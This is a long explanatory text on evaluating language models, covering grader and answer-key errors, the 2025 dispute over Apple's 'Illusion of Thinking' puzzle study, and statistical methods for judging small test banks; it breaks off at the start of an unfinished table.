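Exact matching, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to one on a list, is especially likely to reject right answers to open-ended questions. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared it with human verdicts on 141 answers to factual questions. People judged 115 answers right and 26 wrong. Exact matching rejected all 26 wrong answers but also 48 right ones, so only 26 of the 74 mismatches (35%) were real errors. A looser rule, which accepts any response that contains a listed answer, wrongly rejected only 19 answers but accepted two wrong ones.

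Replacing the program with a model judge doesn't solve this if the judge sees only the same incomplete list. Feng and colleagues looked at 26 other answers that a dataset had marked wrong but people found factually correct. Judges that saw only the listed answers gave them average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1. Judges that could also consult relevant facts gave them average scores of 0.65 to 0.78.

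Vendrow and colleagues measured how many apparent model errors on fifteen older benchmarks came from faulty questions or answer keys. They ran a range of leading models from early 2025, read every question that at least one model had missed, and removed or corrected the faulty ones. Benchmark faults had caused 77% of the apparent errors on SVAMP, the set that includes the question about bags of cookies, and 48% on GSM8K. They had caused only 5% on a set of high-school maths questions and none on two sets of program-generated logic puzzles.

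Cleaning the benchmarks also made the remaining errors better evidence of model mistakes. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen, and "it got full of ink". Most of the models said that "it" was the pen, but the answer key is clearly right that it was the coffee. Before the clean-up, many people had assumed that bad questions caused all of the last few errors on such easy benchmarks.

Newer benchmarks have the same problem, sometimes worse. *Jais 3* (2026) cites earlier estimates that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten standard test sets, and that 6.49% of questions contain errors in MMLU, a popular collection of exam questions. MedCalc-Bench, whose creators used GPT-4 to help produce the answer key, asks models to calculate medical risk scores from patients' notes. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye,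 Tawfik and colleagues (2025) estimate that at least 27% of its test answers are wrong or impossible to calculate from the notes, and that grading with the original key understates the accuracy of leading models by 16 to 23 percentage points. Doctors checked only 50 cases, which the researchers chose because the old and new answers differed so much, so the 27% estimate comes mainly from another language model's calculations.

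A list of model failures can include many questions with disputable answer keys. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested fourteen models on 3,076 medical exam questions, and the twelve models in their main comparison all missed the same 107. They then had Claude Opus 5.5 check the keys for those questions without seeing any of the models' answers, and had a second reviewer defend the key wherever Claude objected. The objections stood for 65 of the 107 questions. Eighteen of those had a plainly wrong key, and most of the others were ambiguous or had another equally good answer.

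Removing all 125 questions with a confirmed objection raised the models' overall scores by only two or three points and hardly changed their order. But if someone had made a probe bank from the 107 questions that every model missed, 61% of its questions would have been doubtful. Adversarial selection therefore not only inflates the failure rate, as described earlier, but also collects questions that have no good answer, because good models miss those too.

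A weakness of this audit is that a language model might make the same mistakes as the other models and agree with them against a correct answer key. Nananukul and Kejriwal have released the disputed questions so that clinicians can check them.

### Wrong answers that match

Graders can also make the opposite mistake and accept a wrong answer, which is a false match. A wrong key can cause this directly. If the key lists 2 bags as the answer, a model that carelessly divides 28 by 14 will get full marks.

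Numerical tolerance is another cause. One of the checkers that Xin tested accepted any number within 0.01% of the key. It rejected answers that were off by one when the key was below 10,000, but accepted all of them from 10,000 upwards, where an error of one is at most 0.01% of the key. Over the whole test, this checker accepted 16% of the answers that were off by one. Readers can't tell from that figure that the problem affects only large numbers.

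Model judges can often reject right answers and accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on a 500-question version of MATH in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A model judge rejected 16.2% of the right answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones, so *s* = 0.664 and *f* = 0.162 in the notation above.

If a model's true error rate were 30%, this judge would report a mismatch rate of 31.3%, but only because its mistakes would nearly cancel out. About 36% of the mismatches would be false, and a third of the real errors would be missing, so the list of failures would be badly wrong. Since that list is usually the point of a probe bank, a judge's accuracy on average scores is not a good enough reason to trust it here. If the model erred only 2% of the time, the score would be far off too, because the mismatch rate would be about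 17%.

A tester can't assume that a judge will be too strict or too lenient without checking that particular judge on the particular task. In an earlier set of 624 answers, Feng and colleagues found that a judge using only listed answers accepted 5 wrong ones and rejected 66 right ones. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages* reports that its judge gave too much credit on multiple-choice questions, so the study went back to comparing the chosen option with the key.

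Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend estimating *s* and *f* from a sample that people have also graded, then using the formula to correct the score. This method is good for large tests but needs a lot of human grading. In one of their examples, the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Bringing the margin of error below five points either way then takes about 200 human verdicts, however many answers the judge has graded.

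The correction also magnifies mistakes, because it divides by *s* − *f*. For the judge on MATH this difference is about 0.5, so an error of one point in the mismatch rate becomes an error of two points in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using the same *f* for two models can create a difference between them or hide one. A judge may reject 3% of one model's right answers and 8% of another's, perhaps because the second model writes in a less familiar style. The formula also corrects only the total and can't show which mismatches are false, so for a bank of a dozen questions, people might as well read all the responses.

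### Checking the matches too

A review of the mismatches alone can only lower the error count. In the formula, it removes the term (1 − *e*)*f* and leaves *es*, which is below the true error rate unless *s* is 1. Reviewers cannot estimate *s* from the mismatches alone. In Ansari and colleagues' audit, too, physicists examined the 250 rejected questions but not the 252 that the graders had accepted, so the audit could only improve the model's record.

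Reviewers can estimate how many errors the program missed by reading a random sample of the matches. Suppose a test produces 1,000 responses, of which 100 are mismatches, and reviewers confirm 80 of these as errors. They then read 90 of the 900 matches, chosen at random, and find 3 wrong answers. At that rate, the 900 matches probably contain about 30 errors. The estimated error rate rises from 8% to 11%, and the program seems to have flagged about 73% of the errors.

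The estimate is rough, since 3 errors in a sample of 90 could plausibly mean anywhere from about 6 to 85 hidden errors. But it is much better than assuming there are none, as a report does if it treats the confirmed mismatches as a complete count. The sample has to be random, because a reviewer who picks out suspicious-looking matches will overestimate the error rate for the rest.

Feng and colleagues used a more efficient version of this design on a set of 998 answers. Their annotators graded all 167 answers on which the new grader being tested disagreed with at least one of three model judges. They also graded a random 233 of the other 831. Each of these counted about 3.6 times in the results, to represent the answers left ungraded. This concentrates the work on the doubtful cases without ignoring the others.

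The same approach can test the answer key. Nananukul and Kejriwal's auditor checked the questions that models got wrong, shuffled together with 60 that all twelve models had answered correctly so that it couldn't tell which were which. It flagged none of the 60. This supports the idea that bad keys are concentrated among the questions that models miss, although with a sample of 60, the true rate of bad keys among questions that all twelve models answer correctly could still be as high as about 5%.

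A two-sided audit can also show that a checker is accurate. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), models had to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, and a program checked their answers. One author reviewed 101 answers that the program had accepted and 76 that it had rejected, and agreed with 99 of the acceptances and 74 of the rejections. Because the review covered both groups, it is evidence that the program was neither too strict nor too lenient. In one of the disputed rejections, the model had correctly replied that there was no counterexample, but the program required one and marked the answer wrong, the same mistake a grader makes when it requires a solution to an unsolvable puzzle.

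## What survived checking in the 2025 dispute over puzzle-solving

In June 2025, a grader that demanded solutions to unsolvable puzzles became part of a very public argument. Six researchers at Apple, four of whom had worked on GSM-Symbolic, had tested reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, reported that these models failed completely once a puzzle passed a certain size. They used four puzzles whose size they could adjust:

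| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line with one empty space, moving only forwards | (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Take *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 crossings for three pairs |
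| Blocks World | Rearrange *n* blocks into a given stack, moving only the top block of any stack | Grows roughly in line with *n* |

"The Illusion of Thinking" tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning, along with OpenAI's o3-mini. It analysed 25 responses for each model and puzzle size, and allowed Claude and the DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). A program replayed each list of moves, and a response failed if it contained even one illegal move.

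On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored close to zero on large ones. Near the point of failure, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. The paper's first version described accuracy as "collapsing to zero", as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Research* (2025), and the revised version changed this to "near-zero". Both versions conclude that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities".

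### River Crossing puzzles with no solution

Alex Lawsen, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, soon published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which pointed out that nobody can solve River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule. A boat with four or more seats can take any number of pairs across, while a smaller boat with *k* seats can take at most 2*k* − 1, which is three pairs for two seats and five for three.

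Apple's team used two seats for two or three pairs and three seats for anything larger. All their puzzles with six or more pairs therefore had no solution, and a model that correctly replied "this is impossible" could not pass. Lawsen adds that models scored zero for recognising this, but quotes no response in which a model did so. Some may have written illegal plans instead. In either case, these scores don't measure how well the models solve puzzles that have solutions.

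In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues drop the puzzles with six or more pairs. They explain that the puzzle's "dynamics shift considerably" at that size, but don't say that the original versions were unsolvable. They also give a much stronger answer, which is that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 crossings.

Their appendix includes an even smaller failure that a reader can check by hand. Claude 3.7 Sonnet planned to take the first actor and agent across, send the first agent back, and then take the second actor and agent across. That leaves the first actor on the far bank with the second agent while the first agent is on the near bank, which breaks the rule. Claude declared the plan valid. The puzzle was solvable, and the prompt had even included a correct solution for two pairs as an example of the answer format.

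Dellibarda Varela and colleagues at the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC) repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles and ten trials per setting. Gemini had little trouble with two-seat boats, where the models Apple tested had failed. Those early failures were real, but not every reasoning model of the time failed on those puzzles. Gemini did much worse with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, but it solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat.

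The success with 100 pairs required almost no planning, although the solution takes 197 crossings. With four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can return, repeatedly, so nobody ever leaves their own agent. A three-seat boat forces pairs to split up, and the solver has to work out who can safely wait with whom. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also wrongly explain why five pairs are so hard. They contrast this puzzle with larger ones that use a three-seat boat, which they believe have more solutions, but by their own rule those puzzles have none. With only ten trials, even ten successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 70%.

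Lawsen found a different fault in Blocks World. The original prompt asked for the minimum sequence of moves, although the grader accepted any valid solution. Finding the minimum sequence is much harder than finding any sequence that works. The revised paper prints the prompt without the word "minimum". In their reply to critics, the authors don't mention the change or say whether they tested the models again.

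### Output limits and the Tower of Hanoi

Lawsen's best-known objection was that the models ran out of room to write their answers. At about 10 tokens a move, a complete solution to the Tower of Hanoi needs this many:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

With 15 disks, the answer is five times as long as the 64,000-token budget, so every model with that budget was bound to fail, however well it could reason. But the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and output limits can't explain the failures at eight because that solution takes up only 4% of the budget.

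Apple's team responded by removing the results for more than 12 disks. The 12-disk results are still doubtful, because the prompt told models to list every move both while thinking and in the answer, and the two lists together would take about 82,000 tokens.

The first version of Lawsen's comment seemed to explain the failures at eight disks too. Lawsen assumed that a model would write out the whole list of moves so far after every move. For *M* moves, that takes about 10 × *M*(*M* + 1)/2 tokens, or 326,400 for eight disks. Readers pointed out that the models don't do this, and Lawsen corrected the formula. (Lawsen had also written that a move takes 5 tokens but calculated with 10.) The corrected limit is about 12 disks, and Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed well before that.

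Lawsen then argues that the models chose to stop early. The evidence is a model's response, posted on Twitter, that describes the pattern and gives "to avoid making this too long" as the reason for stopping. A grader shouldn't count that as a reasoning error. But a list that only stops early contains no illegal move, and Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of the 255 for eight disks. Counting failed lists that broke a rule separately from those that were only incomplete would show how many failures Lawsen's explanation covers.

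The CSIC team tested the output limit directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each request starting from the position where the last answer ended. Every answer was therefore short, but Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four disks onwards, often moving disks back and forth without breaking any rules. The test covered one model with ten trials per setting, but it is good evidence that long answers weren't the only problem.

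### Asking for a program instead

Lawsen also asked four models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did so with "very high accuracy", using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no success rates and concedes in a footnote that there were too few trials for strong statistics. He calls these "the same models" that Apple had tested, but only Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in both studies.

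The result is believable because the program is a common textbook exercise. The same program solves the puzzle with three disks or 15, so adding disks doesn't make it harder to write. Writing the program shows that a model can state the method, but not that it can carry it out move by move.

Shojaee and colleagues reject the use of programs for this reason, comparing it to letting a student use software in an integration exam meant to test understanding. Chan (2025), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, argues in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* that earlier studies had already found such limits, and that Apple's study should change readers' views less than its reception suggested. Chan also asks why anyone should judge a model without its tools. The Decoder quotes Chan as writing that a model with a simple code interpreter "definitely can" do the kind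 of reasoning that Apple's team had in mind. Apple's ban on programs is reasonable for a test of working by hand, but the results then apply only to that ability.

Apple's team also gave the models the method, but they failed at about the same puzzle size as before. For the Tower of Hanoi, this result is useful because the procedure in the prompt produces the right moves directly. The researchers say Checker Jumping confirms the result, but the procedure they supplied for that puzzle is a search that tries every legal move and backs up at dead ends. A model that follows it still has to do the searching, so its failure doesn't show that it can't follow a known solution.

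The way Lawsen's comment was written helps explain some of its faults. An AI model, Claude Opus, did most of the writing, and the first version listed it as an author. Lawsen supplied the main idea, ran the experiments, and noticed the mistake in River Crossing. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen's later explanation that the comment was meant as "obvious satire" and that Lawsen realised "I'd messed up" when people took it seriously. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismisses the comment as an "error-ridden joke". That is a fair description of the original token calculation, but the comment was correct that six pairs can't cross in a three-seat boat.

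### Whether the models collapsed

Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi still falls steeply after excluding the faulty puzzles and those whose solutions were too long for the models to write out. Shojaee and colleagues interpret this fall as a collapse of reasoning, but occasional slips would also produce it. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a model that slips occasionally will go from usually succeeding to almost always failing within a few disks.

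If every move has the same chance *p* of being right, the chance of a perfect solution is *p* raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that a simple formula of this kind fits real results badly. They propose that small errors build up inside the model as a task gets longer, and that the model writes something wrong when the total crosses a threshold. In one simple case of their formula, the accuracy on a task of length *c* is

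accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²))

where *r* measures how noisy the model is. The table below compares the two formulas. In Apple's tests, DeepSeek R1 solved 18.2% of puzzles with eight disks, and both columns use that figure as their starting point, with the number of moves as *c*.

| Disks | Moves | Same chance of error on every move | Errors that build up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% | over 99% |
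| 6 | 63 | 66% | 96% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% | 56% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% | 5% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% | 1% |

These illustrations are not measurements, but they show that accuracy can be nearly perfect at five disks and close to zero at nine without anything special happening to the model in between. Raju and Netrapalli tested their full formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 with about 200,000 prompts. It matched the results closely on most of the eight tasks but failed completely in one case. A flexible curve can fit many kinds of decline, so the good matches don't prove that errors build up as Raju and Netrapalli describe.

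Shojaee and colleagues considered a related explanation, that longer answers contain more slips because the model chooses its words partly at random. They ran R1 with that randomness switched off, and it failed at eight disks instead of nine. This is good evidence against random word choice as the main cause, but the errors that Raju and Netrapalli describe arise inside the model, so switching off the randomness would not remove them.

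Apple's researchers also observed that Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12, which they consider inconsistent. However, if a model has a 1% chance of error on each move, about 39% of its attempts will fail within 50 moves and about 37% will get past 100. Two attempts can easily differ this much by luck, although a consistent difference over many attempts would need another explanation.

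*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that larger puzzles needn't make each move harder. They solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning. In each request, the model received a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to give only the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated each request until one answer was three votes ahead of any other, and discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted.

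In their tests, the error rate per move stayed roughly the same as the number of disks grew, at around one in 1,000 for answers of normal length. At that rate, a model without voting would have practically no chance of getting a million moves right. If a move is chosen only once it leads by three votes, and errors are independent, the chance of choosing a wrong move falls to about one in a billion, so the whole solution would succeed about 99.9% of the time.

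This doesn't show that GPT-4.1 mini can solve the puzzle by itself. The prompt supplied the strategy, and the surrounding program broke up the work and filtered out mistakes. The CSIC test also gave Gemini shorter requests, but did not use voting to catch its slips. Occasional slips also can't explain why the models Apple tested failed at River Crossing, where Claude often broke a rule by the fourth of 11 crossings. Those failures look much more like trouble applying the rule or finding a plan.

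### Newer models

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested later models on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing and Checker Jumping. The models included GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2. They again report high accuracy on small puzzles and sharp falls on larger ones, often by more than 50%. Steep declines therefore persisted in models released after early 2025, though the leading models of late 2026 are newer than those tested.

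Utsho and colleagues assume that accuracy would fall gradually if a model were reasoning and abruptly if it were only matching patterns. But they give the formula in which a constant chance of error per move produces a sharp fall. A person who knew the method perfectly and slipped once in 150 moves would show the same sharp fall, so we can't tell from its steepness whether a model is reasoning or matching patterns.

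"The Illusion of Thinking" grades Checker Jumping with a program that doesn't fully enforce the rules. A checker may jump only over one of the other colour, but the program checks only that there is a checker to jump over. It could therefore accept illegal solutions, which would make the scores too high, so this fault can't explain why they fall. The paper also describes the number of pairs and the size of the boat in River Crossing as freely adjustable, without giving the rule for which combinations have a solution.

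### The claims after checking

| Original claim | Objection | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Models fail at River Crossing as the number of pairs grows | With six or more pairs and three seats, there is no solution | Apple's models mostly failed from three pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well with two-seat boats but struggled with four and five pairs in a three-seat boat |
| Models fail at the Tower of Hanoi beyond a certain size | The answers are too long to write out | This explains failures from 13 disks and perhaps at 12. It doesn't explain those at eight, which also occurred when Gemini gave a few moves at a time |
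| The sharp fall in accuracy is a collapse of reasoning | Small errors add up over long solutions | The fall is real, but its shape doesn't reveal the cause. Small errors are a plausible explanation for the Tower of Hanoi and a poor one for River Crossing |
| Models fail even with the method in the prompt | For Checker Jumping, the method was a search | The claim holds for the Tower of Hanoi with the models tested |
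| Models reduce their effort when puzzles become too hard | Stopping early may be a sensible choice | Gemini also wrote less on the hardest puzzles. Nobody has established why |
| Models lack general problem-solving ability | They can write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi | The models were unreliable at some short planning puzzles and at long exact sequences written by hand. Four puzzles can't establish a general lack of ability |

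## Whether a dozen tasks can rank models

Each model gave 90 responses to the 12 tasks in v2 of Li's bank. After removing grading faults, reviewers confirmed 4 errors by Phi-3 Mini, 7 by Qwen2.5-7B and 21 by Mistral-7B. Li doesn't rank the models, but readers may be tempted to put Phi-3 first, Qwen second and Mistral last.

The order of the first two rests on three responses. Phi-3's error rate was 4.4% and Qwen's was 7.8%, a gap of 3.3 percentage points. If every response were an independent trial, the standard error of the gap would be

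√(0.044 × 0.956/90 + 0.078 × 0.922/90) ≈ 0.036

or 3.6 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so this one runs from a 4-point advantage for Qwen to a 10-point advantage for Phi-3. If the true error rates were exactly the ones Li observed, a tester would need about 800 independent responses from each model to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

Even a gap of three responses may overstate the difference between the models. Phi-3 made four errors, two with each sampling method, and both pairs could come from the same two prompts. Qwen's seven errors could come from as few as four prompts.

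Mistral's last place looks much more certain. Its error rate was 15.6 points above Qwen's, with a standard error of 5.3 points. But this calculation also treats the 90 responses as independent, even though they came from only 12 tasks.

### What 90 responses are worth

A model that gets the question about Lena's pens wrong in one wording will probably get it wrong in several others. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ. If ρ is 0, two responses to the same task are no more alike than responses to different tasks. If ρ is 1, a model gets each task either always right or always wrong. With *n* responses and *m* responses per task, the effective sample size is

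*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Li's v2 data have 90 responses per model and an average of 7.5 per task, which gives:

| ρ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90 |
| 0.04 | 71 |
| 0.5 | 21 |
| 0.74 | 15 |
| 1 | 12 |

Li reports no value of ρ, so 0.5 is an assumption. If it is right, the 90 responses carry about as much information as 21 independent ones, and every standard error roughly doubles. The interval for the gap between Mistral and Qwen then runs from −6 to 37 points, so even Mistral's last place is uncertain. Li's program also drew tasks at random, and some came up more often than others, which reduces the effective sample further, to about 17.

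The values 0.04 and 0.74 come from real evaluations. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, a set of problem templates with changing names and numbers. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws. When the 100 problems came from only 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals, calculated without accounting for the templates, contained the right score only 51% of the time. Doubling the problems per template from five to ten would have reduced the standard deviation by only about 2%.

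The figure of 0.74 is probably too high for Li's data, because Qiu averaged 16 attempts at each problem, which removes much of the randomness in single responses. At the other extreme, ρ was about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software repository, since these can differ greatly from one another. A bank that rewords each task 27 ways is much more like the templates than like these programming tasks.

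Testers can estimate ρ from their own results, but a dozen tasks are too few to do it well. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which account for how similar results are within each group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, this tripled the standard error. Qiu used a related method, which resamples whole groups, on tests with questions heavily concentrated in a few groups. Its 95% intervals contained the right score 85% of the time with 10 templates, 53% with two repositories, and never with one. When ρ came from other questions or earlier models instead, the intervals for average accuracy contained the right value 93% to 98% of the time.

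### Runs, wordings and tasks

The right error bar also depends on what someone wants to conclude. Suppose a tester uses *T* tasks, *W* wordings of each, and *R* runs of each wording. If the tester samples all three at random, the variance of the average score is roughly

V(task)/*T* + V(wording)/(*TW*) + V(run)/(*TWR*)

where each V measures how much results vary at that level. More runs reduce only the last term, and more wordings reduce the last two. Only more tasks reduce the first.

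Miller gives an example where a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. With 12 such questions and one run of each, the standard error of the model's average score would be 14.4 points. Running each question four times would lower it to 10.2, but even unlimited runs would leave it at 8.3. The tester would then know the model's average on those 12 questions precisely, but the 95% confidence interval for its average on similar questions would still extend about 16 points either way.

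A claim about Li's bank alone needs less evidence, because half of the v2 responses came from a uniform random sample of its 324 prompts. In that half, each model gave 45 responses, with 11 confirmed errors for Mistral, 4 for Qwen and 2 for Phi-3. Mistral's error rate is 20 percentage points higher than Phi-3's, with an interval of about 6 to 34, while the interval for the gap between Mistral and Qwen barely excludes zero. Mistral therefore probably does worse than Phi-3 on Li's 324 prompts. For predicting whether it would also do worse on 12 new tasks, the sample size is 12 tasks.

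To answer that question, a tester must also draw the tasks at random. Miller makes this assumption explicit by imagining that a test's questions come from a much larger, unseen population. The tasks in a targeted bank are chosen deliberately, so no formula can connect its score to reasoning questions in general. At best, an interval applies to other tasks the same author might have written in the same way. The intervals below leave out the effect of choosing the tasks, so they show only the minimum uncertainty.

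### Error bars for 12 questions

Even with random questions, the usual formula fails on very small tests. It takes the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and relies on averages following a normal, bell-shaped distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the resulting intervals are usually too narrow on small tests. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, is the result that justifies the normal distribution for large samples.) Here are 95% intervals for a model's true accuracy by four methods:

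| Method | 9 of 12 right | 12 of 12 right |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 51% to 99% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 47% to 91% | 76% to 100% |
| Bayesian, all accuracies equally likely beforehand | 46% to 91% | 75% to 100% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 43% to 95% | 74% to 100% |

For a perfect score, the normal approximation gives an absurd interval of zero width at 100%, as if 12 correct answers proved that the model never fails. The other three methods give mostly similar intervals. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval and consider the exact one wider than necessary. In their simulations with 100 questions, normal intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower on smaller tests.

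The simulations favoured the Bayesian method somewhat, because Bowyer and colleagues mostly drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that the method assumes. When they tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as intervals based on the normal approximation. When questions came in groups, only a Bayesian model of the groups gave reliable intervals at every sample size they tried.

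A bank on which a model makes no errors has a simple upper bound. If the model fails a share *p* of such tasks, the chance of no failures in *n* independent tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is 22% for 12 tasks and 15% for 18. In other words, a model that fails more than a fifth of such tasks would still get through a bank of 12 without an error about one time in 20. (The exact interval in the table allows for a failure rate of up to 26% because it puts only 2.5% in each tail.) To bring the bound down to 5%, a tester would need 59 tasks without an error, and to reach 1% they would need 299. A perfect record over 100 runs of the same 12 tasks would leave the bound for new tasks at 22%.

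### Giving both models the same questions

Comparing two models on the same questions usually gives a more precise result than comparing their separate scores, because both models tend to find the same questions hard. If SE(A) and SE(B) are the two standard errors and *r* is the correlation between the models' scores on each question, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2*r* SE(A) SE(B))

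Li gave all three models the same random seeds, so they saw the same sequence of tasks and a paired analysis should be possible. If ρ is 0.5 and the correlation between models is 0.5 (the value in one of Miller's examples), the standard error of the gap between Mistral and Qwen would fall from 10.9 to 8.1 points. The interval would still just include zero.

In a paired comparison, a bank of 12 questions can't separate two models at the 5% level unless their scores differ by at least six questions. Suppose one model gets 9 right and another gets 11. Only the questions on which they disagree help to separate them, and in the best case for the second model, there are two of these and it wins both. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and two tosses come up the same way half the time. The second model would have to win six questions and lose none before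 the chance of so one-sided a result fell below 5%.

Some readers don't need that level of confidence. Bowyer and colleagues note that a Bayesian analysis can give the probability that one model is better than another. If we assume that all error rates are equally likely beforehand and that Li's responses are independent, the probability that Phi-3 has a lower error rate than Qwen is about 80%. With an effective sample of 21, it drops to around 65%. Someone who had to choose between the two models with no other information could reasonably pick Phi-3, but would have about a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

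### Short tests that can rank models

So far, every question has counted the same. A test can be much shorter if its designers know how hard each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. Item response theory, which designers of school and university admissions tests have used for decades, provides a way to estimate both. In its two-parameter version, the probability that a model of ability θ answers a question correctly is

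P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

The difficulty *b* is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of being right. The discrimination *a* is how steeply the chance of success rises around that point. The information a question provides about the model's ability is

I = *a*² P(1 − P)

and is greatest when the difficulty matches the ability. Information from separate questions adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. Here are three invented questions:

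| Question | *a* | Chance of a right answer | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well matched, discriminates sharply | 2 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Much too easy, discriminates sharply | 2 | 98% | 0.08 |
| Well matched, discriminates poorly | 0.5 | 50% | 0.06 |

About 150 questions of the second kind would provide as much information as 12 of the first. This is a good argument for short tests, and the strongest one. But even 12 questions of the first kind leave a standard error of 0.29 in each model's estimated ability. On a scale where models' abilities have a standard deviation of 1, two models would have to differ by about 0.8 for the test to separate them reliably.

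An adaptive test goes further by choosing each question based on the model's earlier answers. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The program estimates the model's ability, asks the question that provides the most information at that level, updates the estimate using the answer, and repeats. Stronger models soon get harder questions than weaker ones.

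Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, did much to popularise short tests for language models. They estimated scores on MMLU, a collection of about 14,000 exam questions, from only 100 of them. The error averaged about two percentage points and exceeded four for only one of the 99 models tested. They had leaderboard results for 395 models, kept a quarter of the models for testing, and used millions of earlier answers from the rest to choose the 100 questions and interpret the answers to them.

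Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, built an adaptive test from the results of 102 models. They used it to follow six other models through training, and checked whether a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests a similar ability. This table shows how many places the prediction was off by on average:

| Method | 10 questions | 100 questions | 500 questions |
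|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, ordinary accuracy | 20.0 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Random questions, item response model | 14.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Adaptive questions, item response model | 10.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 |

Ten adaptive questions did almost as well as 500 random ones. Even 500 adaptive questions left an error of 8.3 places, so much of the remaining error probably comes from real differences between the benchmarks. The adaptive test also almost never selected questions with wrong answer keys, because these tend to be poor at separating stronger models from weaker ones. Still, when Hofmann and colleagues ran the test until it was precise enough to separate neighbouring models on a leaderboard, it took between about 20 and more than 80 questions for one model, depending on its stage of training, so a dozen would not have been enough at any stage.

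### New models are the hard case

Calibration on old models can mislead a tester about new ones. If none of the calibrating models could answer a group of questions, those questions all get about the same maximum difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish among them more finely, so it would need new data to compare two models that are both better than any used to calibrate it.

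Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 ways of estimating a full score from a few questions, on 19 benchmarks. In one experiment, the known models and the new ones were similar. In the other, the known models were the worst half of the field and the new ones were the best 30%. These are some of the average errors, in percentage points:

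| Method | Questions | Similar models | Stronger new models |
|---|---|---|---|
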